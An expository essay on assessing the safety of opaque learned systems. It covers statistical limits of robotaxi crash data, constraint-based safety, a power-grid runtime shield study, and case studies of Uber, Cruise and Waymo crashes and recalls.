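Kalra and Paddock concluded that nobody could establish safety by test-driving before release. They were right, since Waymo drove most of its driverless miles after it opened to passengers. But fleets have grown much faster than their example allowed. At the 4 million miles a week Waymo reported in its safety update, a fleet would cover 275 million miles in about 16 months.

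Waymo has nearly reached that distance, but with one death. *Data: Waymo robotaxis in Phoenix crash less than humans* (2026) reports that in September 2025 a motorcyclist ran into the back of a Waymo, fell into the road and died after another car hit him. The Waymo may have done nothing wrong, but the death still counts because the human figures include crashes regardless of fault. One death raises the upper bound from 3/*n* to about 4.7/*n*, and the distance needed to match Kalra and Paddock's benchmark to about 435 million miles.

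Their benchmark isn't ideal for a city taxi either, because it includes freeways, motorcycles and rural roads. In the areas that Teoh and colleagues studied, human drivers were in 4,895 fatal crashes over 222 billion miles, or about 2.2 per 100 million miles. At that rate, they would have had about six in Waymo's 271 million miles. The difference would be statistically significant if Waymo had only one, but would just miss the usual 5% threshold if it had two. Because a single crash could change the result, it is still weak evidence, and Waymo itself says that it hasn't driven enough miles to make a claim about deaths.

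Some safety engineers think this is the wrong calculation, because it ignores everything known about a car except its mileage. *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, a December 2025 post to a system-safety mailing list, argues for calculating how much the driving adds to what people could already claim from design and testing. It also warns that any such calculation gives a best case, because it assumes that nothing changes.

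### What the average leaves out

An average can hide a rare but dangerous situation. Suppose Waymo's cars met a certain kind of roadworks once every 100,000 miles, and for that one mile were 1,000 times as likely as a human driver to cause an injury. This would add only about 0.04 injury crashes per million miles and lower the overall reduction from 82% to 81%, even though the road crew would face a much greater risk than from human drivers. Phil Koopman, a safety specialist at Carnegie Mellon University, has argued that aggregate dashboards can serve as public relations that plays down such edge cases, according to Infobae.

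Waymo's safety comparison leaves out some crashes. In October 2025 a routing error sent a Waymo that was not qualified for freeways onto US 101 near the Golden Gate Bridge. It stopped in the right lane, where there was no shoulder. About two minutes later, Understanding AI reports, an SUV trying to get around it hit a pickup truck, which went through a railing and fell more than 15 feet onto the road below. Waymo's comparison would exclude this crash because it happened on a freeway and because nothing seems to have touched the Waymo. Police data also leave out untouched vehicles, so the second exclusion treats Waymos and human drivers alike. But a car that stops in bad places could cause many such crashes without harming its record.

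California's motor vehicle department barred Waymo from freeways in November 2026 after its cars repeatedly entered active construction zones, which the department called an immediate threat to public safety, according to Сега's *Waymo спря безпилотните таксита след инциденти* (2026). The decision is consistent with the 82% reduction on surface streets, since that figure did not cover freeways.

Software updates cause a different problem, because they change the system being measured. An aspirin tablet made next year will be the same drug, so London's doctors can go on using the old evidence. Waymo's figures pool every version of its software because, the company explains, splitting them up would leave too few crashes to analyse. Suppose an update doubled the rate of injury crashes. At 4 million miles a week, the fleet would have about five in the first week instead of the usual three, but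 it would have five or more in about one week out of seven even without any change. Serious-injury crashes would go from one every 23 weeks to one every 11, and it could take years to be sure of the difference. Most of the software carries over from one version to the next, so the old record is still useful evidence, but deciding how much weight to give it requires a judgement about the software that can't be made from mileage figures. Waymo relies on a separate review before each release.

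The confidence intervals also assume that crashes are independent, but cars that share software can all fail together. For the risk that a bad update makes every car fail at once, the number of updates matters more than the number of miles. A company that has issued 50 updates without a fleet-wide disaster can put *n* = 50 into the formula, which gives an upper bound of about 6% on the chance that an update causes one, however many miles its cars have driven.

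### War has no steady record to measure

Arkin's argument requires the same kind of comparison for weapons, but almost none of the necessary data exists. To show with 95% confidence that a weapon attacks the wrong target in fewer than 1 in 1,000 strikes, an army would need about 3,000 consecutive strikes without such an error. Someone would also have to establish what each strike hit, which is difficult because the army that fired often doesn't control the ground afterwards and both sides have reasons to misreport who died. Drone hit rates don't help much because they count a hit on an unlawful target as a success.

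The human data needed for the comparison are missing as well. Waymo can use police reports and mileage estimates that American authorities were already collecting. No authority records how many times soldiers could have shot a civilian and didn't, which is the rough equivalent of miles driven. The Iraq survey shows that soldiers behave badly often enough for Arkin's hope to be reasonable, but their reported attitudes don't give an error rate per attack.

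Even 3,000 verified strikes might not predict the result of the next one, because the enemy changes the conditions on purpose. They might discover, for example, that a tarpaulin or a coat of paint makes the software target a bus instead of a tank. A track record is more useful for predicting things the enemy can't easily affect, such as how often a warhead fails to explode.

Average error rates also pose a legal difficulty, because the International Committee of the Red Cross wants commanders to judge what a weapon will do where they activate it, and they can't judge that from an average over a whole war. A weapon that errs once in 1,000 strikes overall could err in half its strikes near a bus depot. Tests that resemble the planned attack would be more relevant, but each set of conditions would need its own tests.

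### Large blackouts are too rare to count

Power grids have plenty of routine events to measure. Utilities can count how often a relay disconnects a healthy line, or how long a voltage stays out of bounds, and compare a new device with an old one within months. A learned controller that did better on these measures would be a reasonable choice for that particular job, much like the diagnostic programs London discusses.

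The grid failures people fear most are cascades that black out a whole region. Suppose a region has one every 20 years on average. Engineers would need 60 years without one to show, with 95% confidence, that a new controller was no worse. By then the power stations, the lines and probably the controller would have changed. Pooling data from ten regions would cut the wait to six years, but only if the grids were alike and their blackouts independent. Running the same controller in all of them would make independence harder to assume.

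A grid controller's early record could be misleading. The controller might halve the number of ordinary outages while doubling the risk of a regional blackout, from one in 20 years to one in 10. There would still be a 61% chance that its first five years passed without a blackout, and every figure the utility had collected would show an improvement. Engineers can run the controller through millions of simulated faults to get far more events to count, but the simulation contains only the interactions that somebody knew to include.

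## The case for limits outside the machine

A utility can restrict what a learned controller is able to do even if it cannot explain the controller or wait 60 years to see whether it causes a regional blackout. For example, it can connect the controller to one substation instead of fifty, or install a separate device that blocks any command that would overload a line. People who favour this approach want engineers to set limits that hold whatever the software computes, because they think that full explanations of large networks are too far off and that good average performance can hide rare disasters.

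A speed cap is a simple case. The car in the earlier example braked 18 metres from a pedestrian, slightly too late to stop from 15 metres per second. Capped at 10 metres per second, it would need only 8.3 metres and would stop almost 10 metres short of the pedestrian, whether or not anyone knew why the detector's score had been 0.48.

### Safety as a set of constraints

In *A New Accident Model for Engineering Safer Systems* (2004), the MIT engineer Nancy Leveson argued that safety is a property of a whole system, not of its parts. A valve is reliable if it opens when its specification says it should, but whether opening is safe depends on the rest of the plant. She describes a chemical reactor in England whose programmers had been told to make the computer leave every control as it was and sound an alarm if anything went wrong. A sensor signaled low oil in a gearbox just after the reactor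 had received a catalyst, when the computer was only beginning to increase the cooling water. The computer sounded the alarm and held the water at a low flow, so the reactor overheated and discharged its contents into the air.

Every component had worked as specified, so more reliable components would not have helped. Leveson's remedy is to work out which states of the whole system are dangerous, write constraints that keep the system out of them, and give someone or something, such as a manager, regulator or machine, the job of enforcing each constraint. She thought software made this more urgent, because physics limits how complicated a mechanical device can get, while programmers can easily build something whose behaviour they cannot predict. She was writing about conventional automation, but the point applies at least as well to learned controllers. *Assured Autonomy* (Dai, Simchi-Levi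 and colleagues, 2026) argues that AI systems need more explicit constraints as they gain autonomy, because rare failures can account for most of the harm. The paper is conceptual, though, and does not measure how much such constraints help.

Constraints can also protect particular groups. In *Redefining Safety for Autonomous Vehicles*, Koopman and Widen (2024) imagine a driving system that halves road deaths but doubles pedestrian deaths. In a city with 100 road deaths a year, 20 of them pedestrians, the total would fall to 50, of whom 40 would be pedestrians. Someone who looked only at the total would approve the system. Koopman and Widen would instead define safety as meeting a set of constraints, one of which could be that pedestrians face no extra risk.

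They accept that constraints like this may reduce the overall benefit. If the city refused the system, 50 more people would die each year than if it approved it. The company might be able to fix the problem with pedestrians first, but the deaths would continue in the meantime. This is the strongest objection to putting constraints ahead of averages. Better engineering can make this disagreement about values arise less often, but can't settle it.

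### Limits on cars, weapons and grids

For driverless cars, the main limit is the operating domain. California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) approves the area where a company may operate, and Waymo's map of Northern California shows an extension that the DMV approved on November 21, 2025. Some limits depend on the vehicle. The DMV's *Final Statement of Reasons* describes a rule that keeps driverless heavy trucks off local roads with speed limits of 25 miles per hour or less, unless they need those roads to reach their operating domain.

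A human driver who meets a flood or a snowstorm can decide to turn back. A driverless car has to keep itself within its operating domain, the conditions it was designed for. Al-Refai, Shahbaz and colleagues (2026) write in *Engineering Trustworthy Agentic AI for Critical Systems* that, under the international standard ISO 21448, developers should define this domain, and the system should detect when it has left it and switch to a safe fallback.

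Commanders can limit where an autonomous weapon operates, for how long, and which types of target it can attack. In *Autonomous Weapons and Operational Risk* (2016), Paul Scharre of the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, explained these limits in terms of *damage potential*, the harm a weapon could do before a person can correct it. Damage potential depends on the warhead, the amount of ammunition, how far and fast the weapon can strike, and how quickly a person can intervene. Since identical weapons probably share the same flaws, Scharre wants armies to consider the combined damage potential of all copies in use.

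He compares two weapons that home in on radars. The American HARM missile flies for about four and a half minutes, so a pilot has to fire it at a known or likely radar. The Harpy can search a wide area for more than two and a half hours. Suppose both had a flaw that made them attack civilian radars, and an army launched six, one every ten minutes, before discovering the flaw after an hour. If they were HARMs, all six would have landed by then and no more would follow. If they were Harpies and only one had struck, five could still be searching, and the army might have no way to recall them. The same flaw would have more chances to do harm in the Harpy because it flies longer.

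A weapon that attacks only radars or tanks is less dangerous to civilians than one that attacks people, if it can tell the difference. Armies already combine limits on target type with other limits in air and missile defence. According to Scharre, more than 30 countries had defences that could fire automatically under human supervision. These were used only to protect occupied bases and vehicles against objects rather than people, with operators close enough to disable them by hand. Limits on time or area reduce how many wrong targets a weapon can hit, but they do not make any single strike more likely to be right.

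On the grid, a protective relay disconnects an overloaded line whether a neural network or a person overloaded it. This saves the line from overheating, but the power then flows through other lines and may overload them too. Grid operators therefore also follow a rule, often called *N-1*, that the grid must be able to survive the loss of any one element, such as a line, transformer or generator.

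In the earlier example, three lines with a limit of 100 megawatts each were carrying 240 megawatts to a city. When one failed, the other two exceeded their limits and the city lost power. Under N-1, operators would let the lines carry only 200 megawatts and get the other 40 from a power station inside the city. If a tree then brought down one line, the other two would carry 100 megawatts each and stay connected. The operators would then have to reduce the flow to 100 megawatts quickly so that the grid could survive the loss of another line.

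The rule leaves a third of the lines' capacity unused on a normal day, but it gives operators a limit that they can check and that applies to any controller. Checking a network of 10,000 components takes about 10,000 simulations, one for each possible loss, compared with 50 million to check every pair. The rule's main weakness is that it tests only single losses, so it gives no assurance about most cases in which two components fail together.

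### A runtime shield, step by step

A fixed limit on flows can be wasteful, so some researchers check each action as the controller proposes it. Malik (2026), in *Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning with Runtime Safety Shielding for Power Grid Operation*, tested a runtime shield of this kind on simulated grids. It works as follows:

1. At each time step, a learned policy receives the load on every line, the output of the generators, the demand and the layout of the network. A load of 1.0 means that a line is at its thermal limit.
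2. The policy, a small neural network trained by reinforcement learning, proposes an action, such as disconnecting a line so that power takes another route.
3. The shield simulates the grid one step ahead with that action and finds the highest load on any line.
4. If the highest load is within the limit, the action goes ahead. Otherwise the shield rejects it and substitutes another.

If the policy proposes disconnecting a line, and the simulation shows that this would raise the load on a neighbouring line from 0.90 to 1.07, the shield rejects the proposal. Engineers may not know why the policy made the proposal, but they can follow every step of the calculation that led to its rejection, which they can't do with Waymo's AI-based shield.

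Malik gives the limit as 1.0 in the main text and 0.98 in an appendix. The paper also describes the substitute in two ways, as the safe action closest to the proposal and as doing nothing.

In the main stress test, Malik forced one line out of service on a small grid and let each controller run for up to 200 steps. One version used a "hierarchical" policy, which chooses among predefined changes to the network's layout and leaves a lower layer to carry them out. The results are averages over 20 runs:

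| Controller | Steps survived | Peak line load | Actions rejected per run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary policy, no shield | 50 | 1.21 | 0 |
| Ordinary policy with shield | 158 | 1.14 | 23.6 |
| Hierarchical policy with shield | 200 | 0.85 | 0.25 |

The shield tripled how long the ordinary policy survived, but the average peak load was still 14% above what the lines could safely carry, which was the limit the shield was meant to enforce. One likely reason is that the outage itself overloaded some lines. The shield can only reject actions, and after the outage every available action, including doing nothing, may have broken the limit.

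The hierarchical policy did much better, and its shield rejected only one action in every four runs. This suggests that most of its success came from the policy itself, though Malik does not report how it performed in the stress test without a shield. Blocking bad actions is also not enough if the controller rarely proposes good ones. Under normal conditions, a controller that proposed random actions through the shield lasted only 102 steps, compared with 188 for the shielded learned policy.

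Malik also tested the policies on a larger grid, with 59 lines, that was not used in training. Every version survived all 200 steps with or without a shield, so a shield kept the network running longer only on the small grid. On the larger grid, the shield rejected about 12 of the hierarchical policy's actions per run and lowered its peak load from 0.98 to 0.87. But the ordinary policy peaked at only 0.88 without a shield, so changing the policy lowered the peak load almost as much.

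Shielding a real grid would be harder. In these tests, the shield could look ahead using the simulator's own model, but a utility would need a model of its actual network. If that model left out how some solar installations disconnect, the shield could approve an action that caused an overload. Malik acknowledges that real use would require fast, reliable substitutes for the simulator, and that looking one step ahead may miss overloads that develop later.

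### Knowing when a limit has been reached

A car needs only a speedometer to obey a speed cap, and a relay needs only a current sensor to enforce a current limit. A battery that lasts 20 minutes will end a drone's flight without any software. A rule to keep out of roadworks is much harder to enforce, because the car must first recognise them. It does so with learned perception, whose errors the limit is supposed to contain.

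Koopman and Widen give two examples. A network trained on too few images of people in yellow clothing might not recognise a construction worker in yellow as a person. It might also treat the yellow tape around an emergency scene as harmless plastic and drive through it. In neither case would the car detect that it had left its operating domain. Tightening the written limit may not help, as Waymo found when its cars kept entering closed freeway lanes.

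The same problem affects limits on target type. A Harpy can reliably restrict itself to transmitting radars, because its sensor detects transmissions directly. But restricting a drone to tanks is only as reliable as the network that recognises them, and an enemy will try to fool that network.

The best reply is to choose limits that simple sensors can check. A road authority could mark a whole stretch of freeway as closed on the car's map, so the car would not have to identify cones. An army could give a drone a smaller battery, which would limit its range even if jamming kept it from determining its location. These crude limits also prevent many trips and strikes that would have gone well. But engineers can understand the limits completely, even if they understand little about the software inside the machines.

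Another reply is to let the car ask a person when it is unsure. In *Solving Edge Cases with Remote Assistance* (2026), Koopman points out that the car must first notice the problem and reduce the risk while it waits. It then needs a working connection and a skilled assistant who is free, understands the scene and has the authority to act. In Austin in January 2026, a robotaxi asked a remote assistant if there was a school bus with active signals. The assistant wrongly said no, and the car drove past the bus.

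### When the fallback is dangerous

When a driverless car cannot continue, it usually stops to reach a stable state that engineers call a *minimal risk condition*. Stopping prevents most crashes, but a car stopped in the wrong place can block an ambulance. Koopman and Widen cite at least 55 reports of robotaxis interfering with San Francisco's emergency services in 2023, a count the fire department later raised to 74. Nobody definitively showed that these delays injured anyone, but crash rates would not reveal such an injury. Koopman objects in *Robotaxi Scaling Is Just Beginning* that a claim of "fewer crashes" does not answer complaints about blocked fire trucks.

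A much larger failure followed in December 2025, when a power cut darkened traffic signals across about a third of San Francisco. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) explains that its cars treat dark signals as four-way stops but sometimes ask staff for confirmation. The cars got through more than 7,000 dark signals that day, but they sent so many requests at once that a backlog formed and some cars waited in the road. Fortune's *What happened when Waymo robotaxis met a San Francisco blackout* (2025) reports that stopped cars blocked intersections and that Waymo suspended its service until the following evening.

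A hypothetical example shows how a sensible check can fail at scale. Suppose a team can answer 60 requests from cars an hour and normally receives 40. If a power cut raises the number to 100, the backlog grows by 40 an hour. After three hours, 120 cars are waiting, and the last will wait two hours. The legal scholar Bryant Walker Smith noted in *On Waymo's Traffic Jams* that some robotaxis in San Francisco also blocked others. He suggested that a company may have to free particular cars first, which is difficult if its system treats every car separately.

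Waymo had introduced the confirmation requests out of caution during its early deployment. After the power cut, it gave the cars more information about outages so that they could cross dark intersections more decisively. This made the system safer partly by relaxing a safeguard. The problem was foreseeable. In 2024, after an overloaded phone network had left a group of robotaxis stranded near a concert, Koopman and Widen asked what would happen to driverless cars if a disaster cut power to traffic signals.

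Supporters of limits can respond by limiting the fallback too. Smith wants the definition of a minimal risk condition to include a minimum standard, which would rule out pausing in a live lane where a human driver would not. Koopman and Widen propose that cars pull out of the way of a fire truck with its siren on, even if the software detects no risk of a collision, and avoid roads where another robotaxi is already stuck. These rules would help, though the car would still have to recognise the fire truck.

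Some systems have no safe state. The English reactor overheated because its computer left the controls alone, and doing nothing could be just as dangerous on a grid with an overloaded line. The choice is harder for weapons. A drone that loses contact with its operator can leave without firing, which protects civilians but abandons the mission. Scharre describes a "fail-dangerous" setting that lets the drone defend itself and attack only targets people have already approved, and a "fail-deadly" setting that lets it attack new targets as well. In a war with constant jamming, drones would spend much of their time in fallback mode, so armies would have a strong incentive to choose a more permissive setting.

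### Accidents that safeguards do not remove

In *Normal Accidents* (1984), the sociologist Charles Perrow argued that some systems will have serious accidents however many safeguards engineers add. These systems are complex, meaning that their parts can interact in ways nobody anticipated, and *tightly coupled*, meaning that trouble in one part spreads to others before people can respond. Each new safeguard is another part that can fail or interact with the rest.

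The standard example is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania in 1979. As Scharre recounts it, moisture from a leaking seal got into an unrelated system, which shut off two cooling pumps. Emergency pumps started automatically, but workers had left one of their valves closed, and a repair tag hid the light that would have shown this. The reactor shut itself down but stayed hot. A relief valve, whose indicator light had failed, opened as designed to lower the pressure but then stuck open, letting a third of the cooling water escape.

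All this took 13 seconds. The control room had some 2,000 alarms, and the operators needed eight minutes to find the closed valve and two hours and 20 minutes to find the open one, a relief valve that was installed as a safeguard but became the leak. No learned controller was involved, and engineers could later explain each step.

Leveson describes a similar case on a NASA experimental aircraft that used two versions of its control software to protect against errors. All the software problems in flight tests came from the extra code that managed the two versions, while the simpler control software worked perfectly. Safeguards on a grid can also make a disturbance worse. In the 2025 Iberian blackout, generators disconnected as a protection against high voltage, which pushed the voltage higher.

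Perrow's claim is hard to refute, because any system with some chance of failing will fail eventually. It matters whether that takes ten years or ten thousand, but he thought nobody could predict the rate accurately. Some organisations have made accidents much rarer. The US Navy lost 16 submarines outside combat between 1915 and 1963, about one every three years. It then introduced SUBSAFE, a strict programme covering design, materials, construction and testing. By 2003 it had lost only one more submarine, which the programme had not certified. Scharre, who reports these figures, doubts that many different armies could apply the same discipline to autonomous weapons.

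Perrow's argument is also weaker against some limits than others. A runtime shield adds software, a model of the grid and more ways for things to go wrong, but arming a drone with one missile instead of six adds nothing that can malfunction. The spare capacity that the N-1 rule requires gives operators time to respond after a line fails, which makes the grid less tightly coupled.

Spare capacity and short missions cost money or reduce military advantage, so people tend to weaken these limits over time. Leveson notes that before the 1984 gas leak at Bhopal in India, the chemical plant's owners had cut staff, postponed maintenance and stopped refrigeration in a series of decisions, none of which was meant to cause a disaster. Perrow recommended comparing the worst accident a system could cause with the cost of an alternative, and giving up some systems entirely. For weapons, Scharre prefers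 to have a person approve each target whenever communications allow, so that someone can stop the next strike after a mistake.

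## Self-driving cars: the failures and their causes

The evidence about opaque systems is better for self-driving cars than for armed drones or power grids, because robotaxis record their crashes on video, their operators have to report those crashes, and American investigators publish much of what they find.

Opacity caused a crash only if people would have prevented the crash had they been able to read the software's logic. If engineers could read the faulty rule and left it in place, the fault is an ordinary design error, even if the car also contained opaque software. Opacity can also do lesser harm by delaying the diagnosis or leaving people unsure whether a fix has worked.

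### Uber in Tempe, 2018

On the night of March 18, 2018, a test car operated by Uber killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed her bicycle across a wide road in Tempe, Arizona, away from any crosswalk. No self-driving car had killed a pedestrian before. The safety driver had been looking at her phone. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the federal agency that investigates transport accidents, reconstructed the last few seconds in *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019):

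| Seconds before impact | How the software classified her | Where it predicted she would go |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | vehicle | not into the car's path |
| 5.2 | other object | nowhere (stationary) |
| 4.2 | vehicle | nowhere |
| 3.9 | vehicle | along the next lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | switching between vehicle and other | switching between nowhere and along the next lane |
| 2.6 | bicycle | nowhere |
| 2.5 | bicycle | along the next lane |
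| 1.5 | unknown object | nowhere, but partly in the car's lane |
| 1.2 | bicycle | into the car's lane |

The car's radar detected Herzberg from about 110 metres away, which left plenty of room to stop. But whenever the software reclassified her, it discarded her earlier positions. Without them, it couldn't calculate her speed, so it treated her as stationary. Suppose a person is 6 metres to the left of a car's path, and 5.7 metres from it a fifth of a second later. She is approaching at 1.5 metres per second and will reach the path in 3.8 seconds. If the software deletes the first reading, it can't calculate her speed or arrival time from the 5.7-metre reading alone.

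When the classification held steady for a moment, the software had a track of her movement, but it combined the track with an assumption about her goal. It assumed that vehicles and bicycles would follow their lane, and it did not account for pedestrians crossing outside a crosswalk. It therefore predicted that she would travel along the lane she was walking across.

The software detected an emergency 1.2 seconds before impact but held back hard braking for one second while it checked the hazard. Uber had added this delay because false alarms were making its cars brake needlessly. By the end of that second the car could no longer avoid her, and Uber had designed the software to slow only gradually in that situation and sound an alert. If the car had braked at the software's maximum of 7 metres per second squared from the moment it detected the emergency, it would have hit her at about 17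 miles per hour instead of 39, assuming the brakes reached full force at once. Uber had also disabled Volvo's built-in emergency braking whenever Uber's software was driving.

Opacity played at most a small part in the crash. The changing classifications probably came from a learned model, and nobody may ever know why one reading produced "bicycle" and another "other". But those changes need not have been fatal. Uber's engineers had chosen to delete an object's track history when its classification changed, to leave out jaywalkers and to delay the brakes, and they could have found all three choices by reading their own design. After the crash, Uber made the software keep the history and removed the delay. The NTSB named the safety driver's inattention as the probable cause, and listed Uber's weak risk assessment and supervision of its drivers among the contributing factors.

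### Cruise in San Francisco, 2023

On October 2, 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless taxi from Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. The taxi braked but ran over her and stopped. Then it started to pull over with her still underneath, dragging her about 20 feet at up to 7.7 miles per hour. She survived with serious injuries.

Cruise hired the law firm Quinn Emanuel and the engineering firm Exponent to investigate, and it published their findings in January 2024. The software had wrongly inferred that something had struck the side of the car. Cruise had programmed its cars to leave the traffic lane after a side collision, which is often sensible because a stopped car can cause another crash. If the software had located the impact correctly, the taxi would have stayed where it was. One of its cameras had the woman's legs in view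 the whole time, and the software detected them briefly but never classified or tracked them. The taxi finally stopped because it detected that its wheels were turning abnormally. An attentive driver who had just seen a person disappear in front of the car would have got out to look.

Cruise's engineers could trace the mistake from the car's logs. By early November the company had recalled 950 cars and changed the software so that they would stay stopped after a similar crash. It is harder to judge whether anyone could have found the flaw earlier, but a test with a person trapped under the car would have revealed it without anyone having to interpret a neural network.

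Regulators also lacked information because Cruise withheld it, a problem that better interpretability research would not have solved. Quinn Emanuel found that more than 100 employees knew about the dragging before the company met officials on October 3. In those meetings, staff played or tried to play the full video, sometimes over a poor internet connection, and didn't mention that the car had moved again. Cruise's first written report to NHTSA, the federal road-safety regulator, left out the dragging too, and the company later admitted in a criminal case that it had filed a false report. Cruise lost its deployment permit and its permit to test without a driver, according to the California State Assembly.

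### A flooded road

Waymo's first recall of 2026 concerned a hazard that its software had detected. On April 20, an empty Waymo came to a flooded stretch of a 40 mph road. According to the company's account in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), the car detected water that it might not be able to cross, slowed down and kept going. Engadget's *Waymo recalls over 3,800 robotaxis that might drive onto closed freeways* reports that this happened in San Antonio and that the flood swept the car away. The recall became public in May and covered 3,791 cars.

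The software had the information it needed but responded wrongly, so better sensors wouldn't have saved the car. Waymo left the recall form's field for the cause of the defect empty, so outsiders can't tell whether an engineer had written a rule that was too permissive or a network had learned to treat deep water as passable. A permissive rule would be an ordinary design error, but engineers might not have been able to discover a network's error until a car encountered a flood.

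Waymo responded on the day of the incident by restricting its cars' operating domain, changing its maps and weather controls to keep them away from faster roads when and where floods were likely. With this approach, the car doesn't have to judge how deep the water is, but somebody still has to predict where the water will be. In May Waymo paused service in Georgia and Texas because its cars were entering flooded streets, according to CBS News' *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents*.

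### Closed freeway lanes

Roadworks have caused Waymo more trouble than floods. Waymo described the early events in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026). One car on April 11 and five more on April 19 drove past ramp-closure signs into planned freeway roadworks in Phoenix. Waymo restricted freeway driving until it had improved how its cars responded to closures. On May 18, seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between cones into lanes where construction was under way. One passenger, Elliot Slade, told CBS News that his car sped up as it passed the construction signs and that police chased it (*Waymo recalls thousands of robotaxis after some vehicles entered freeway construction zones*).

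Seven cars made the same mistake in one day, probably because they shared the same software. Waymo took its cars off freeways again, this time until it could identify and address the root causes. In June it recalled 3,871 cars. It described the defect as giving too much priority to avoiding other freeway hazards "and/or" failing to recognise the construction zone. Fixing the first fault, which could lead a car to drive between cones it had recognised to avoid a slow truck, requires changing the car's priorities, while fixing the second requires better perception. The update addressed both faults and made cars slow down when they might be in roadworks. Waymo also gave its remote staff more ability to help, and freeway trips resumed on June 25.

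By October the cars were entering closed lanes again:

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| October 1 to November 6 | Eight cars enter closed freeway lanes |
| November 6 | Waymo tightens its operating domain to reduce exposure to closures |
| November 9 | Three more cars enter a coned-off construction area |
| November 10 to 11 | Waymo adds further restrictions |
| November 11 | California bars driverless Waymos from all its freeways |
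| November 19 | Waymo files a recall covering 4,488 cars |

Waymo says none of the 11 entries led to a collision or injury (Rivers, *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*, 2026). In another incident, on November 6, highway patrol officers were slowing all traffic on Interstate 280 so that someone could clear debris, and a Waymo tried to get around them until they blocked it with their cars (Police1, *Driverless Waymo tries to pass CHP traffic break*).

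California's DMV cited that incident and the three entries of November 9, on US 101 near Burlingame, in explaining its ban. It noted that the November incidents happened despite an earlier restriction and the corrections made after May. The ban will last until Waymo shows that its cars can detect and respond to construction zones, emergency vehicles and similar situations. Waymo may still test on freeways with specialists at the wheel. The company also suspended driverless freeway trips elsewhere in the country, and in late November it was still working on a permanent fix.

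Eleven entries without a collision are weak evidence that entering a closed lane is safe. If each entry had a 24% chance of ending in a collision, 11 in a row would still avoid one about 5% of the time. Waymo could object that the department acted against a fleet that had hurt nobody in these incidents and has a much lower overall injury rate than human drivers. But road workers would bear most of the risk from these entries, and they haven't chosen to ride in a robotaxi.

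A review of crashes would not have revealed the problem either. Understanding AI found that when Waymo's own mistakes contributed to a serious crash, the car had almost always been too cautious. Driving into a closed lane is the opposite mistake, and so far it has caused no crashes. It is also rare. Waymo gives more than half a million rides a week, so 11 entries in 40 days is about one in every 260,000 rides, although the rate per freeway ride must be higher. A trial of 100,000 rides with the same mix of trips would have had only about a one in three chance of including one.

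Opacity has probably made this problem harder to fix. Waymo believed in June that it had dealt with the causes, but by October it was clear that some remained. If the software had recognised closures by a readable rule, engineers could have worked out which arrangements of cones, signs and patrol cars the rule would miss. With learned perception, they have to find the gaps by testing. But roadworks vary a great deal, and the autumn closures may have differed so much from the spring ones that a written rule would have missed them too. Waymo has not published enough about the individual entries to show whether a readable rule would have done better.

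The November 6 restrictions, which limited the cars from outside the driving software, are an easier case. They failed within three days, probably because they only reduced the cars' exposure to closed lanes, whereas a ban on all freeways rules it out.

### The officer behind the traffic

Waymo filed a second recall of the same 4,488 cars on November 19, because of a crash on May 8 at an intersection where police were directing traffic by hand. The fullest account is in Tiền Phong's *Taxi không người lái lại mắc 2 lỗi an toàn lớn*:

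1. An officer signalled a Waymo to stop. The software recognised the signal, and the car stopped before the line.
2. Vehicles crossing the intersection blocked the car's view of the officer.
3. The crossing traffic cleared, and the way ahead looked empty.
4. The car set off, although the officer had not signalled it to go.
5. Another vehicle emerged from behind an obstruction, and the two collided.

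Waymo found that its software did not reliably keep following the stop command while the officer was out of view. The company knows of no other collision with this cause. According to AutoSpies' *Waymo Recalls Its ENTIRE Robotaxi Fleet*, Waymo began sending out a fix in mid-September and finished in early November, about six months after the crash.

This crash resembles the one in Tempe, where Uber's software detected Herzberg in time but deleted her past positions each time it reclassified her. Waymo's software recognised the officer's command in time but dropped it when other vehicles got in the way. More sensitive sensors would not have prevented either crash, because the software had already received the information it needed. The public knows less about the mechanism behind the Waymo crash. The NTSB identified the design choice that erased Herzberg's track, but Waymo has not said whether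 an engineer wrote the rule that let the command lapse or a network learned to rely on what was in view.

Programming the car to obey every stop signal until it sees another signal wouldn't fully solve the problem, because the car could wait indefinitely if the officer left while a bus blocked its view. Somebody has to decide how long a command stays valid and what counts as a sign that the officer has gone. They can then test those rules by hiding an officer behind a bus. Running this test before release would probably have revealed the flaw, even to people who couldn't explain the software.

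### School buses and a remedy that may not have worked

American drivers must stop for a school bus flashing its red lights. In autumn 2025, Waymo's cars began to stop for school buses and then drive on while children could still be crossing. Waymo gave an unusually clear explanation in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025). Its software had long included a feature that kept cars from getting in the way of priority vehicles, including buses. In mid-September, the company widely deployed an update that changed how the software predicted what other road users intended to do. After the update, the software sometimes determined that a car waiting for a school bus was in the way of the bus or another priority vehicle, so the car moved off.

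Both parts were reasonable on their own, since cars should avoid blocking buses and better predictions usually make driving safer. The danger came from combining them, and the old feature had caused no such trouble before the update. This case comes closest to a failure caused by opacity, because Waymo released a change without being able to foresee its effect on an existing feature. Even so, the company might have caught the problem by testing the new version in every situation involving a school bus. Waymo's filing doesn't describe the tests it ran before the release.

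Waymo found the cause fairly quickly once the cars were on the road. Its engineers noticed a rise in violations and identified the interaction in October. The company updated every affected car between November 5 and 17, and recalled 3,067 cars in December. It knew of 12 citations and no collisions related to the fault, but the harm could have been severe. The Austin school district recorded one Waymo passing a bus moments after a student had walked in front of it, while the student was still in the road, according to BGR's *Waymo Issued A Huge Safety Recall On Its Self-Driving Cars*.

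The violations continued after the update. The school district counted at least five after Waymo assured it of a fix, though some may have involved cars still waiting for the new software. By December 5 the district had counted 20 since the start of the school year, and it said the latest citation came after Waymo announced that the problem was solved, according to CBS News' *Waymo recalls more than 3,000 vehicles over faulty software following school bus*. More followed in January and on March 25.

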